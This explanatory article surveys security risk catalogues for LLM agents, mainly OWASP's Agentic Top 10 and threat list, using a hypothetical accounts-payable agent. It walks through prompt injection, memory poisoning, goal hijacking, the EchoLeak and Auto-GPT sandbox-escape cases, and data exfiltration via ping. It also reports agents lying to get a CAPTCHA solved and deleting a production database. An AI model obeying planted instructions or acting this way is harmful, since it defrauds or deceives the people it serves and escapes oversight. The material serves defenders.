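# How security risk catalogues for autonomous LLM agents are organised and used

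## What is an LLM agent, and what is a risk catalogue for?

An LLM agent is software in which a large language model (LLM) chooses the steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools. A tool is any function or outside service that the software can call, such as a database query or an email account. If a chatbot without tools gives a wrong answer, the user may not act on it, but an agent can itself send an email, change a record or pay a bill.

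A risk catalogue is a published, structured list of ways that attackers can exploit a class of systems or that those systems can fail, usually with countermeasures. Publishers of catalogues for LLM agents include OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit whose volunteers write free guidance on software security; MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government; and Microsoft. Older security guidance mostly covers software whose steps a programmer fixed in advance, whereas in an agent the model chooses the steps as it runs, and outside text can influence its choices.

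### The parts of an agent

In a hypothetical example, a company uses an accounts-payable agent to handle its suppliers' bills. The agent reads a supplier mailbox, queries an invoice database, keeps notes between sessions, pays invoices through a banking tool and passes disputes to a second agent.

An LLM agent is built around a model that runs in a planning loop. A program gives the model a goal and the information gathered so far, and the model proposes a step. The program carries out that step and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the program stops it. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, describes some versions of the loop in which the model also splits the goal into smaller ones or criticises its own earlier steps. Developers give the model very different amounts of freedom. Some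 hard-code the sequence of steps, while others let every decision depend on the conversation and the model's reasoning.

The model itself produces only text. To use a tool, it writes the name of a function and the values to pass, such as a payee, an account number and an amount, and the surrounding program makes the call. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. The accounts-payable agent uses the mailbox, the invoice database and the bank as tools, but a mistaken call to the bank would do far more harm than a mistaken search of the mailbox.

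An agent's short-term memory holds the user's requests, the agent's tool calls and the results of those calls from the current session. Long-term memory is kept in external storage and persists between sessions. The accounts-payable agent's notes are long-term memory, so a note from March can affect a payment in April. Many agents also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the program searches a store of documents and copies the passages it finds into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it responds.

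The agent also has its own identity, with credentials such as a service account or an access key, so that it can identify itself to the bank and the database. OWASP calls these non-human identities and warns that they may lack the session-by-session oversight that human logins receive. The accounts-payable agent uses the same bank credentials for every payment, whichever supplier's email prompted it.

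Finally, an agent can be linked to other agents. When the accounts-payable agent passes on a dispute, the second agent receives text and acts on it with its own tools and credentials. Errors can spread the same way. In one of OWASP's examples, an agent misreads an anomaly in a financial transaction as legitimate, and the agents after it confirm the mistake and act on it.

### Instructions and data in one stream of text

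Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the weakness by comparing it with SQL injection, an older one. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name or an address, and a carelessly built website runs it. Developers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, in which the website sends its command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command.

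An LLM offers no such separation. It reads its prompt as a single sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts which token is likely to come next. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of an email all enter that sequence, and nothing in the model's workings separates the instructions it should follow from the text it should only read. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve them for interview, and the model may comply. This is called indirect prompt injection, because the attacker puts the instructions in content the system will read and doesn't need to access the system itself. Any email in the supplier mailbox could contain such instructions.

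Developers can make such attacks harder by training models to give priority to the developer's instructions, marking outside content as data, or trying to detect injections before the model reads them. David C argues that these measures lower the odds of a successful attack but can't rule it out, because the model itself does not distinguish instructions from data. He bases this on how models work rather than on a count of attacks, and concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. An agent's designer therefore has to assume that an attacker who gets text in front of the model could gain the use of the agent's tools.

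### The confused deputy

Prompt injection matters most when the program has powers that the attacker lacks. A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The name comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, which Norm Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy*. Customers there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

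The customer had no right to alter that file, and the compiler code that wrote the output had been correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own and the customer's, which it had no way to keep separate. His solution was to replace file names with "capabilities", references that identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The customer could then give the compiler only permissions the customer already had.

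An agent can fall into the same position. In OWASP's example, an attacker who cannot run a sensitive database query directly persuades an agent with broad query rights to run it. David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's fix requires a program to keep different parties' requests separate, which an LLM cannot do reliably because it reads everyone's words as one stream. David C therefore puts more weight on using non-LLM code to limit what the whole system can do. In the accounts-payable case, the agent that reads a supplier's email has authority over the company's bank account that the supplier lacks.

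### An attack on the accounts-payable agent

An attacker forges or takes over a supplier's email address and uses it to send a message about a new bank account. The message includes a claim, aimed at the agent, that the finance department has already checked the details. The agent saves the account number in its notes as "verified" and ends the session without paying anybody. A month later, the supplier sends a genuine invoice. The agent finds the matching record in the invoice database, looks up the supplier in its notes and proposes a payment to the attacker's account, which it describes as "verified".

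Fraudsters sent false bank details to human clerks long before agents existed, but an agent's memory adds a delay that makes the fraud harder to spot. In the later session, the invoice is genuine, the amount is right and the agent has permission to pay. The only support for the word "verified" is a sentence the attacker wrote a month earlier. Security researchers call this memory poisoning, which means planting false or malicious content in what an agent stores and later relies on. Microsoft says an assistant with a poisoned memory then treats the planted material as the user's legitimate preferences.

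In August 2024, researchers from Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, carried out a similar attack on a real assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a company's emails and files. They sent an email containing false bank details for a supplier. When a user asked Copilot for that supplier's details, it returned the false ones and presented them as coming from a trustworthy document. Fortune (2024) reported that the researchers did not need to break into any email account. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes a victim who then transfers money to the attacker, but MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, classes the case as an exercise. It is therefore evidence that the deception worked, but not that a company lost money. The false details were also in a searchable email rather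 than in the assistant's own notes, and Copilot left the payment to a person, whereas the invented company's accounts-payable agent has a banking tool.

### Threat, vulnerability, risk, failure mode and technique

The catalogues do not all list the same kind of thing, although people often use these five words interchangeably. Readers who miss the difference will find the catalogues harder to compare.

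The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a glossary of definitions from its security publications. The glossary defines a *vulnerability*, in several wordings, as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. It mostly defines *risk* as a measure that combines the harm an event would do with its likelihood. In *Defining Risk, Threat and Vulnerability*, the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice restates NIST's guidance on *threat* as any circumstance or event that could adversely affect an organisation's operations. A *failure mode* is a way in which a system goes wrong, whether or not an attacker caused it. A *technique* is a specific method that an attacker uses to reach an intermediate aim, which MITRE calls a *tactic*. One such tactic is persistence, which means keeping a foothold in the system over time.

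| Term | In the accounts-payable example | Where to find lists of them |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | An outsider corrupts the agent's notes | OWASP's threat list, where memory poisoning is T1 |
| Vulnerability | The agent saves bank details from an email without checking them elsewhere | Public databases of flaws in particular products |
| Risk | The likelihood that the company pays the attacker, taken together with the loss | OWASP's Agentic Top 10, as general kinds of risk |
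| Failure mode | The agent presents an unchecked note as a verified fact | Microsoft's taxonomy |
| Technique | Sending an email that gets the agent to store a false entry | MITRE ATLAS, where poisoning an agent's context is AML.T0080 |

Risk is the hardest of these to publish in a list, because the likelihood and cost of the fraud depend on the company's payment limits, how many suppliers it has, and whether anyone phones a supplier before changing an account number. A catalogue can name the kind of risk, but the company has to estimate its likelihood and cost. Unlike threats, failure modes don't need an adversary. If the accounts-payable agent misreads a digit in a genuine email and later calls the account "verified", the money still goes to the wrong account.

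### What organisations do with a catalogue

Publishers of risk catalogues put shared vocabulary first. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) gives it as the goal of the company's original taxonomy, and Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, offer their list as "a shared language". With shared terms, a buyer asking a vendor about memory poisoning can point to the same definition the vendor uses, and a tester's report can use the same name as the developer's design document.

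Catalogues are also used in threat modelling, the structured search for what could go wrong in a particular system. OWASP sets out four questions for it: what is the team building, what could go wrong, how will the team respond, and was that response good enough? A catalogue mainly helps with the second question. The designers have to describe the system themselves, and an entry applies only if the system has the part it concerns. For example, an entry on poisoning long-term memory doesn't apply to an agent that stores nothing between sessions.

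Most catalogue entries suggest controls. OWASP's proposals against memory poisoning include validating content before the agent stores it, isolating sessions from one another, and keeping snapshots so that staff can roll back a corrupted memory. Microsoft suggests requiring outside authentication or validation for every memory update. In the accounts-payable case, this could mean adding a new account number to the agent's notes only after someone in finance has confirmed it with the supplier. A control's inclusion in a catalogue does not show how well it works.

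Testers use the entries to plan attacks and to track which entries they have tried. MITRE advises teams that attack their own systems to pick out the relevant ATLAS techniques, build attack paths from them, and rank those paths by likelihood and severity. Microsoft recommends its taxonomy to security staff as a guide for probing a system before launch, and to governance and risk staff as an overview of how agents fail. An auditor can ask, for each entry, which control the company relies on and what evidence supports it, or why the entry does not apply.

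An audit of this kind can reveal missing defences only for the threats on its list. OWASP deliberately leaves general software threats out of its agent guide and refers readers to its other publications for them. A company that checked only the agent entries could still have an ordinary, well-known security hole in its invoice database.

### When the main catalogues appeared

The catalogues for agents are recent. OWASP first published its threat list, *Agentic AI* (2025), on 17 February 2025, and Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes followed in April. ATLAS grew out of a matrix that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations drew up in 2020, but its first techniques for agents came in the September 2025 release, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). Zenity, which worked on them with MITRE, counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques in that batch. In December 2025 OWASP released the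 Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10, and a revised threat list that runs from T1 to T17. Microsoft updated its taxonomy in June 2026, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases.

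## What does the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications contain?

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications describes ten kinds of risk, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. ASI stands for Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group that wrote the list. The group condensed it from its longer guides as a starting point for people who build or defend agents (OWASP, 2025). The bot-detection company HUMAN Security notes that the document opens with two general principles: least agency (giving an agent only the autonomy its task needs) and observability (being able to see what it did).

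### Aims and authors

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides that NIST published a month after the list's release, states four aims. The list's leaders want to direct attention to ten top risks, with examples and countermeasures for each. They also want to keep the list current with evidence from real incidents, connect it to other standards, and consult widely. The slides name NIST, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, Airbus, JPMorgan and Microsoft among the organisations consulted.

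John Sotiropoulos chaired the work, with Keren Katz as co-lead. OWASP (2025) reports more than 100 contributors in its press release. An expert board of eleven reviewed the text, including Apostol Vassilev of NIST, two members of Microsoft's AI red team and two researchers from the Alan Turing Institute. Some of those involved work for companies that sell protection for agents. They know the attacks at first hand, but their employers also gain when buyers worry about them. Michael Bargury, for example, co-founded Zenity, whose researchers planted the false bank details in Copilot.

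Some sources still use names from earlier drafts, including "Agent Behavior Hijack" for ASI01 and "Memory & Context Injection" for ASI06. The final names are "Agent Goal Hijack" and "Memory and Context Poisoning", which Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* uses.

### The anatomy of an entry

Each entry opens with a description of the risk and how it arises. It also includes examples, attack scenarios, prevention guidance and references (Berenstein, 2025, *OWASP top 10 for agentic applications 2026*). The entry cross-references other OWASP lists, especially the Top 10 for LLM Applications (the LLM Top 10).

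Velida's *Preventing Agent Goal Hijack in AI Agents* quotes much of OWASP's prevention guidance for ASI01. OWASP tells designers to treat all natural-language input as untrusted, give tools the least privilege they need, and require human approval for high-impact actions. It also tells them to lock the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, so that changes go through review, and to record the agent's normal pattern of tool use and raise an alert when it changes.

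A less familiar suggestion is the "intent capsule", a signed record of the agent's goal and limits that accompanies each cycle of the planning loop. OWASP calls this "an emerging pattern" and asks designers only to evaluate it. This wording matters because the same guidelines also include least privilege, a control that has been used for decades.

Will Velida, a software developer, applied the guidance to a small agent that answers questions about his fitness data. Its tools accept only a correctly formatted date or a number within set limits. Even if an attacker takes over the agent's goal, the model can't pass a database command where the tool expects a date.

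### ASI01: Agent Goal Hijack

In a goal hijack, an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do or how it chooses its steps. The attacker can place instructions in an email, a web page, a tool's output or a message from another agent. Because the model reads instructions and data as one stream, the planted instructions can redirect the whole plan. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI01* distinguishes this from traditional prompt injection, which targets a chat model's output rather than an agent's planning loop. When the planning loop is the target, one manipulated input can lead to many tool calls.

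OWASP illustrates this entry with EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. In the variant that Sotiropoulos describes, an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to someone in the target company. When that person later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot instead collects earlier emails and attachments and sends them outside the company. This is a "zero-click" attack because the victim never has to click a link. Copilot uses the victim's permissions, so checking whether the user can read those emails would not stop the attack.

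A hijack can also be subtle. In one of the list's scenarios, a calendar invitation contains an instruction that steers an agent towards easy approvals. Each approval still complies with the written policy, but together they defeat its purpose.

ASI01 is easy to confuse with ASI02, tool misuse, because a hijacked agent usually goes on to misuse its tools. A hijack changes the agent's goal, whereas an agent can misuse a tool while still pursuing the task its owner set. For the accounts-payable agent, the most useful control against a hijack would be requiring someone in finance to approve every change of bank account, regardless of the email's contents.

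### ASI02: Tool Misuse and Exploitation

Here the agent stays within its permissions but uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way. OWASP's definition, which review-board member Chris Hughes (2025) quotes in the newsletter *Resilient Cyber*, includes examples such as deleting valuable data, running up charges on a paid service and sending information to outsiders. The model chooses the tool and its input values, and may base both choices on ambiguous or malicious text.

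In Sotiropoulos's example, a tool accepts plain-language requests such as "clean old items", and an attacker supplies text that leads the agent to count valid records as old. The agent, which has permission for each step, deletes the records and then emails a summary, including the affected data, to an outside address. Berenstein reports a subtler scenario, in which a coding agent is allowed to use "ping", a harmless command that checks whether a server responds. An attacker gets the agent to ping a remote server repeatedly and smuggles data out in the address lookups that the command triggers.

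ASI02 covers cases in which the agent already has the authority it uses, whereas ASI03 covers cases in which someone gains authority they should not have.

OWASP's countermeasures include least agency, tight permissions for each tool, approval of individual actions, and limits on where the agent can send data. Numerical limits also help. In *Preventing Tool Misuse in AI Agents*, Velida describes how an attacker could run up Velida's bill by making his agent request 100 years of fitness data. His tools reject any range longer than 365 days. A banking tool could reject payments above a set amount, or to any account added in the past week.

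Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate ASI02 with the 2025 compromise of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, which they present as a case of legitimate tools being used destructively. The case could equally be listed under ASI04, because a compromised assistant is also a supply-chain problem for the companies that install it.

### ASI03: Identity and Privilege Abuse

An attacker can gain access by exploiting how agents inherit, store or pass on credentials. The underlying weakness is that many agents have no identity of their own and act under a user's or an application's. OWASP calls the result an "attribution gap". PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* adds that this gap makes least privilege impossible, because nobody can limit an agent's permissions separately from those of the account it uses.

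In Sotiropoulos's example, a coding assistant holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a service where programmers store code. When the assistant hands a task to a less trusted agent, it also passes on the token. An attacker then sends the second agent a crafted request that causes it to make a private code repository public or delete it. Agents can also keep credentials longer than they need them. Berenstein describes an IT agent that keeps its login details after installing updates. Later, a user without administrator rights persuades the agent to reuse the open session and create an unauthorised account.

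Some cases under ASI03 look like ASI07, insecure communication between agents. For example, a low-privilege agent may relay a payment request to a finance agent, which makes the payment without checking who first asked for it. This case belongs under ASI03 because the finance agent accepts another agent's request as sufficient authority. The sender is genuine and nobody has altered the message, so it does not fall under ASI07.

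The main countermeasure is to give each agent its own identity, with permissions that cover one task and then expire, and to recheck its authority at each action. Velida points out in *Preventing Identity and Privilege Abuse in AI Agents* that an agent sharing its host application's identity also gets all of that application's access. The accounts-payable agent could read invoices under one credential and receive a separate one for each approved payment. The launch announcement mentions leaked credentials under ASI03 but names no incident.

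### ASI04: Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities

ASI04 covers outside components that are malicious from the start, or that an attacker compromises or tampers with in transit. A company can inspect outside suppliers' code before releasing its software, but an agent may also load tools, prompt templates or connections to other agents while it runs, after any such inspection. In one scenario, an MCP server poses as the email service Postmark and secretly copies the attacker into every email the agent sends.

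The security firm Zealynx distinguishes ASI04, which concerns whether a loaded tool is trustworthy, from ASI02, which concerns whether the agent uses its tools safely. The two overlap when an attacker poisons a tool's description, which the model reads to decide when and how to call the tool. OWASP's own scenarios also mix the two risks. Berenstein lists a case under ASI02 in which an agent means to call "report_finance" but calls a malicious tool named "report", although the presence of that tool is itself a supply-chain failure.

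OWASP recommends defending against ASI04 by keeping an inventory of components and their origins, pinning the versions in use, and isolating third-party tools so that a bad one can do little damage.

These measures fit the fake Postmark server better than they fit the GitHub MCP exploit, the incident OWASP attaches to the entry. In Sotiropoulos's account, an agent uses an MCP tool for routine GitHub operations such as listing repositories. An attacker crafts metadata or parameters that make the tool return text suggesting further actions. The agent follows these suggestions using its own credentials, which can expose data or delete a repository. The attacker never replaces the tool, so checking its origin would not have helped. The controls on untrusted text under ASI01 would have been more relevant.

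### ASI05: Unexpected Code Execution

Remote code execution, or RCE, means that an attacker can run commands on someone else's computer. Agents give attackers new ways to do this because many write and run code as part of a task. Malicious text can influence the code they write or cause them to download and run a program.

The incident here involved Auto-GPT, an agent program that can browse the web and run commands. Sotiropoulos credits the finding to Positive Security. A user gives Auto-GPT a routine task that leads it to a web page the attacker controls. Auto-GPT follows instructions on the page to download and run a script. The script runs inside a Docker container, which is meant to isolate programs from the rest of the machine, but weaknesses in the container's configuration let the script escape and run on the host computer.

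A command line is a tool, so running a harmful command could also count as tool misuse. ASI05 is a separate category for cases where text turns into running code, because an attacker who can run arbitrary code is no longer limited to the functions the designer provided.

OWASP recommends isolated environments, checks before code reaches live systems, and human approval for code that needs elevated rights. The Auto-GPT case shows that isolation depends on careful configuration. The surest protection is to leave out code execution where the task does not need it, as in the accounts-payable agent. Velida says in *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents* that some exposure remains even then, because the agent's own software still runs somewhere and its tools still receive values that the model wrote.

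### ASI06: Memory and Context Poisoning

The fraud against the accounts-payable agent belongs most clearly under ASI06, OWASP's entry for memory poisoning. The entry covers long-term notes, document stores and the text in the model's current context.

The incident OWASP cites is an attack on the memory of Gemini, Google's assistant. The attacker writes text designed to enter Gemini's long-term memory, where it changes stored facts and instructions. Gemini retrieves the altered material in later tasks and can still give wrong answers weeks afterwards. Sotiropoulos expects memory to matter more as companies adapt agents by changing what the agents remember instead of retraining the model. Training happens under controlled conditions, but an agent's memory can change at any time during use, including through text from strangers.

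ASI06 differs from a goal hijack in that its effects persist. If staff delete a malicious email before the agent reads it again, they may end a hijack, but the agent will still have any false account number it has already saved. The distinction is less clear for short-term context, since malicious text in the current session could count under either entry.

OWASP recommends validating content, isolating sessions, and accepting memories only from authenticated, curated sources. Expiry dates can limit the damage from a bad memory. In Velida's *Securing AI Agents*, the fitness agent's stored conversations expire after a set time. But a supplier's bank details have to last for years, so the accounts-payable agent would do better to look them up in a controlled record than to rely on its memory.

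### ASI07: Insecure Inter-Agent Communication

ASI07 covers messages between agents, which an attacker may be able to read, alter, forge or replay if the system lacks encryption, proof of the sender's identity, or checks on what a message means. Many agents find one another through a directory and communicate by a shared protocol such as Google's Agent2Agent (A2A). In OWASP's example, an attacker copies a genuine agent's description and uses it to register a fake agent. Other agents then send their instructions to the fake agent, and the attacker can read or change them.

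The countermeasures come largely from ordinary network security. They include encrypting the channel, signing each message, and adding timestamps and unique session identifiers so that an old message can't be reused. A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody changed it, but the content may still be false. If the accounts-payable agent sends the dispute agent a signed message containing the fraudster's account number, the message passes all these checks. The resulting damage would fall under ASI08.

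The launch announcement doesn't link ASI07 to any named incident. The entry also doesn't apply to some systems. Velida marks it "N/A" for his fitness agent, which has no other agents to communicate with.

### ASI08: Cascading Failures

ASI08 covers cascading failures, in which a single fault, such as a model's false statement, a malicious input or a corrupted tool, spreads through connected agents until the harm reaches the whole system. The entry concerns the spread, so the original fault may belong under another entry.

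In Berenstein's financial example, an attacker poisons the data of an agent that analyses markets, and the agent raises its risk limits. A second agent uses those limits to set larger positions, and a third carries out the trades. Compliance software detects only valid activity, because each agent has followed the figures it received. In Sotiropoulos's example, which involves no attacker, a security agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack, and other agents respond by shutting down services that were working normally.

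OWASP's countermeasures are meant to stop a fault at the next boundary. Designers should isolate agents from one another, grant tool access for a single use, and check outputs before the next agent acts on them, with a person involved where the stakes are high. The check must use information that the faulty agent did not supply. For example, the dispute agent could look up a supplier's account number in the company's master records instead of accepting the one in the message. The launch announcement names no incident for this risk, as with ASI07.

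### ASI09: Human-Agent Trust Exploitation

This entry covers cases where an agent misleads a person into taking the harmful step. An attacker or a badly designed system exploits the trust that people place in fluent, confident software. In one example, similar to the accounts-payable case, a poisoned memory entry influences Copilot to tell a finance worker that a supplier payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified". The worker then approves the payment, which is fraudulent.

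The poisoning falls under ASI06. ASI09 covers the effect on the worker, who sees a plausible reason and has no easy way to check it. In other entries, OWASP recommends human approval as a control against goal hijacks, tool misuse and unexpected code execution, but approval offers little protection if the approver knows only what the agent reports.

The guidance for ASI09 therefore concerns the approval step, and includes explicit confirmation, logs that nobody can alter, and interface design that discourages automatic agreement. In the accounts-payable case, the approval screen could show the email that supplied the new account number and warn that nobody had confirmed the number by phone. The launch announcement doesn't include a named incident for this entry either.

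### ASI10: Rogue Agents

ASI10 covers agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope and act harmfully, whether through compromise or gradual drift. The entry cites an incident in which a coding agent at the software company Replit deleted a production database. Unlike a goal hijack, which describes how an attacker redirects an agent, ASI10 describes misbehaviour that may no longer involve an attacker. The main countermeasures are close monitoring and a quick way to isolate or stop the agent.

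### The division of ground with the LLM Top 10

OWASP's older LLM Top 10 covers any application built on a language model, including chatbots. Its 2025 edition, which the agentic entries refer to, lists prompt injection (LLM01), improper output handling (LLM05), excessive agency (LLM06) and seven other risks, including data poisoning and misinformation. The list mostly treats the model as a component that takes in text and training data and produces text. The developer has to protect the inputs and check the output.

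The agentic list treats the model as an actor whose goals, tools, memory and messages to other agents can each be attacked. Berenstein writes that it regards agents as "principals", the security term for parties with an identity that can exercise permissions. Microsoft summarises agent failures as rarely "bad output" and more often "bad outcomes".

Several agentic entries extend an entry in the older LLM list. LLM01 covers hidden instructions, such as one in a supplier's email, and ASI01 covers cases where such an instruction takes over an agent's multi-step plan. LLM05 covers applications that pass a model's output to other software without checking it, and ASI05 extends its countermeasures to agents that run code. PointGuard AI calls ASI03 the agentic evolution of LLM06, which covers models with more functions, permissions or autonomy than their task needs.

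LLM06 also shows that the two lists overlap. According to Sotiropoulos's summary, it already describes agents that choose their tools and call the model repeatedly, using earlier outputs to guide later steps. The agentic list divides that subject into narrower parts.

A company with an agent needs both the LLM list and the agentic list, since an agent inherits the weaknesses of the model inside it. Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* recommends the LLM list for risks in the model and application, OWASP's separate MCP guidance for tool connections, and the agentic list for autonomous actions, delegated identities, memory and multi-agent systems. Akto, which sells security software, also warns that none of them is a complete checklist. The cross-references to the LLM list may be out of date, because OWASP has since published a 2026 edition of that list.

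### Different kinds of entry in one list

The ten names do not all describe the same kind of thing. They fall roughly into five groups:

| What the name describes | Entries |
|---|---|
| Something an attacker tries to do | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack; ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse; ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning; ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation |
| A weak component or connection | ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities; ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication |
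| A harmful action by the agent | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation; ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution |
| A consequence | ASI08 Cascading Failures |
| A condition of the agent | ASI10 Rogue Agents |

Commentators' vocabulary reflects the mixture. Microsoft calls the entries "failure modes", while Berenstein calls them threats, vulnerabilities and risks within a single article.

Mixing attacker techniques with other kinds of risk makes the list easy to read, because people can start from the part of the problem they recognise. A network engineer will understand insecure communication between agents, and a finance director will understand the risk of a clerk approving a payment because the software's output sounded confident. A list of attacker techniques alone would be more uniform, but probably less useful to the finance director.

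The drawback is that entries overlap, often because one leads to another. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a chain in which a goal hijack leads to tool misuse, then cascading failures, then misplaced human trust. The accounts-payable fraud could produce a similar chain. The forged email is arguably a goal hijack (ASI01), the false note is memory poisoning (ASI06), and the payment is tool misuse (ASI02). If a clerk approves the payment because the agent calls the account "verified", ASI09 applies too. Testers might therefore differ on whether to report this as one finding or four.

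The Amazon Q and GitHub cases would each fall under a different entry if they were classified by cause instead of effect, so the number of cases under each entry is a poor measure of how often each problem occurs.

Overlap also complicates the assignment of controls. A company can make one team responsible for signing messages between agents, which addresses much of ASI07, but no single control covers ASI08 because the first fault can come from almost anywhere. A tester's report is more useful if it records the whole sequence and the entry for each step, rather than filing the fraud under one number. The team responsible for the agent's memory can then see that its part of the failure came before the payment.

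## In what other ways can agent risks be sorted?

The OWASP Top 10 lists attacks, weaknesses and consequences together. Other publishers sort risks by a single principle, such as what the agent can do, which layer of the system a problem belongs to, how the system fails, or what the attacker does next. The forged email to the accounts-payable agent falls into a different category under each principle.

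### By capability: OWASP's threat list

OWASP's longer guide describes 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17. Readers find them by answering six yes/no questions about their own system, which OWASP calls the decision path. Each "yes" leads to a group of threats.

Step 1 is to check whether the agent decides for itself how to reach its goals. If it does, three threats apply. In intent breaking and goal manipulation (T6), an attacker changes the agent's plan, all at once or by adding small sub-goals, so that the agent drifts while its reasoning still looks sensible. If the agent reviews its own work, an attacker can also trap it in endless self-analysis so that it never acts. Misaligned and deceptive behaviours (T7) cover agents that pursue a goal by harmful or forbidden means, sometimes without any attacker. In one of OWASP's examples, an agent hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep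 software out, by falsely claiming to have a vision impairment. Repudiation and untraceability (T8) arise when the logs lack the detail needed to establish what the agent did or why.

Step 2 concerns stored memory. If an agent uses it, the agent may be exposed to memory poisoning (T1) and cascading hallucination attacks (T5). OWASP illustrates memory poisoning with a travel-booking agent. The attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule until the agent's memory lists chartered flights as free, and the agent then books them without payment. In a cascading hallucination attack, a false statement enters the agent's memory or its messages to other agents, and later decisions build on it. For example, an attacker who plants a false treatment guideline in a medical agent could make its recommendations steadily worse.

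Step 3 asks whether the agent acts through tools, system commands or outside services, and it opens more threats than any other step:

- Tool misuse (T2): an attacker manipulates a booking agent's function call so that it reserves 500 seats instead of one.
- Privilege compromise (T3): an attacker uses an agent's access to several company systems to get from personnel data to financial data.
- Resource overload (T4): a flood of requests uses up the agent's quota of calls to an outside service, which blocks legitimate users and runs up costs.
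- Unexpected remote code execution and code attacks (T11): an agent that manages servers writes a set-up script with hidden commands that extract secrets and turn off logging.
- Insecure inter-agent protocol abuse (T16): a malicious agent exploits missing checks in a protocol such as A2A, so that a deletion goes ahead without the user's consent.
- Supply chain compromise (T17): a harmful model, library, tool or prompt template reaches the agent through a trusted supplier.

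Step 4 covers whether the system relies on authentication to verify users, tools or services, and it leads to only one threat, identity spoofing and impersonation (T9). For example, an attacker might find an agent's long-lived access token in badly configured cloud storage and use it to pose as the agent. The attacker could then call the company's services directly, bypassing the safeguards in the agent's conversational interface.

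Step 5 is to determine whether the agent depends on people to function. If it does, attackers can overwhelm human reviewers with so many requests that they approve them without looking closely (T10), or use the agent to manipulate a person who trusts it (T15).

Step 6 covers systems with several interacting agents. Attackers can poison the communication between agents (T12), for instance by forging messages that suggest the other agents already agree. A rogue agent (T13) can split a fraudulent transaction among several lower-privilege agents so that no person checks the whole. In human attacks on multi-agent systems (T14), someone exploits how agents delegate to one another, such as by passing a request back and forth until each agent assumes that another has validated it.

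For the accounts-payable agent, the answer is "yes" at every step except the fifth, because the agent pays invoices without waiting for a person. That leaves 15 threats to consider. If the company adds a human approver, which OWASP recommends as a defence against goal hijacks, the fifth answer becomes "yes" and the company must also consider T10 and T15. The approver is still worth having despite these added threats.

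The questions are coarse. Step 3 raises T11 for any agent with tools, so the designers of the accounts-payable agent have to rule it out themselves because their agent never writes code. A "no" can also lead designers to skip a relevant threat. A system that verifies nobody's identity does not rely on authentication, so its designers could answer "no" at step 4 and skip impersonation, even though impersonation would be especially easy in that system.

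Sorting by capability suits a team that wants to know which threats apply to a system it is still designing, since the team only has to describe the system. It is less useful for showing that many threats can have the same cause. OWASP's sample analysis of an office copilot, an assistant connected to a user's emails and files, lists 11 threats and, for eight of them, gives an example that starts with indirect prompt injection. A team that took the threats one at a time could design eight separate defences without noticing that the attacker gets in through the same inbox each time.

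### By architectural layer: MAESTRO

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that publishes guidance on cloud security, sorts threats by where they occur in the system's architecture. Its MAESTRO framework (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome), which Ken Huang introduced in 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers, each of which is examined for threats.

| MAESTRO layer | In the accounts-payable example |
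|---|---|
| 1. Foundation Models | The language model that proposes each step |
| 2. Data Operations | The invoice database and the agent's stored notes |
| 3. Agent Frameworks | The program that runs the planning loop and calls the tools |
| 4. Deployment and Infrastructure | The servers on which that program runs |
| 5. Evaluation and Observability | Logs, alerts and performance checks |
| 6. Security and Compliance | Access rules and audit duties, which cut across all the other layers |
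| 7. Agent Ecosystem | Suppliers, the bank, the dispute agent and other parties the agent deals with |

MAESTRO adds a group of cross-layer threats, which start in one layer and do damage in another. They are supply chain attacks, lateral movement (going from one compromised component to the next), privilege escalation, data leakage, and goal misalignment cascades, in which one agent's distorted goal spreads to others.

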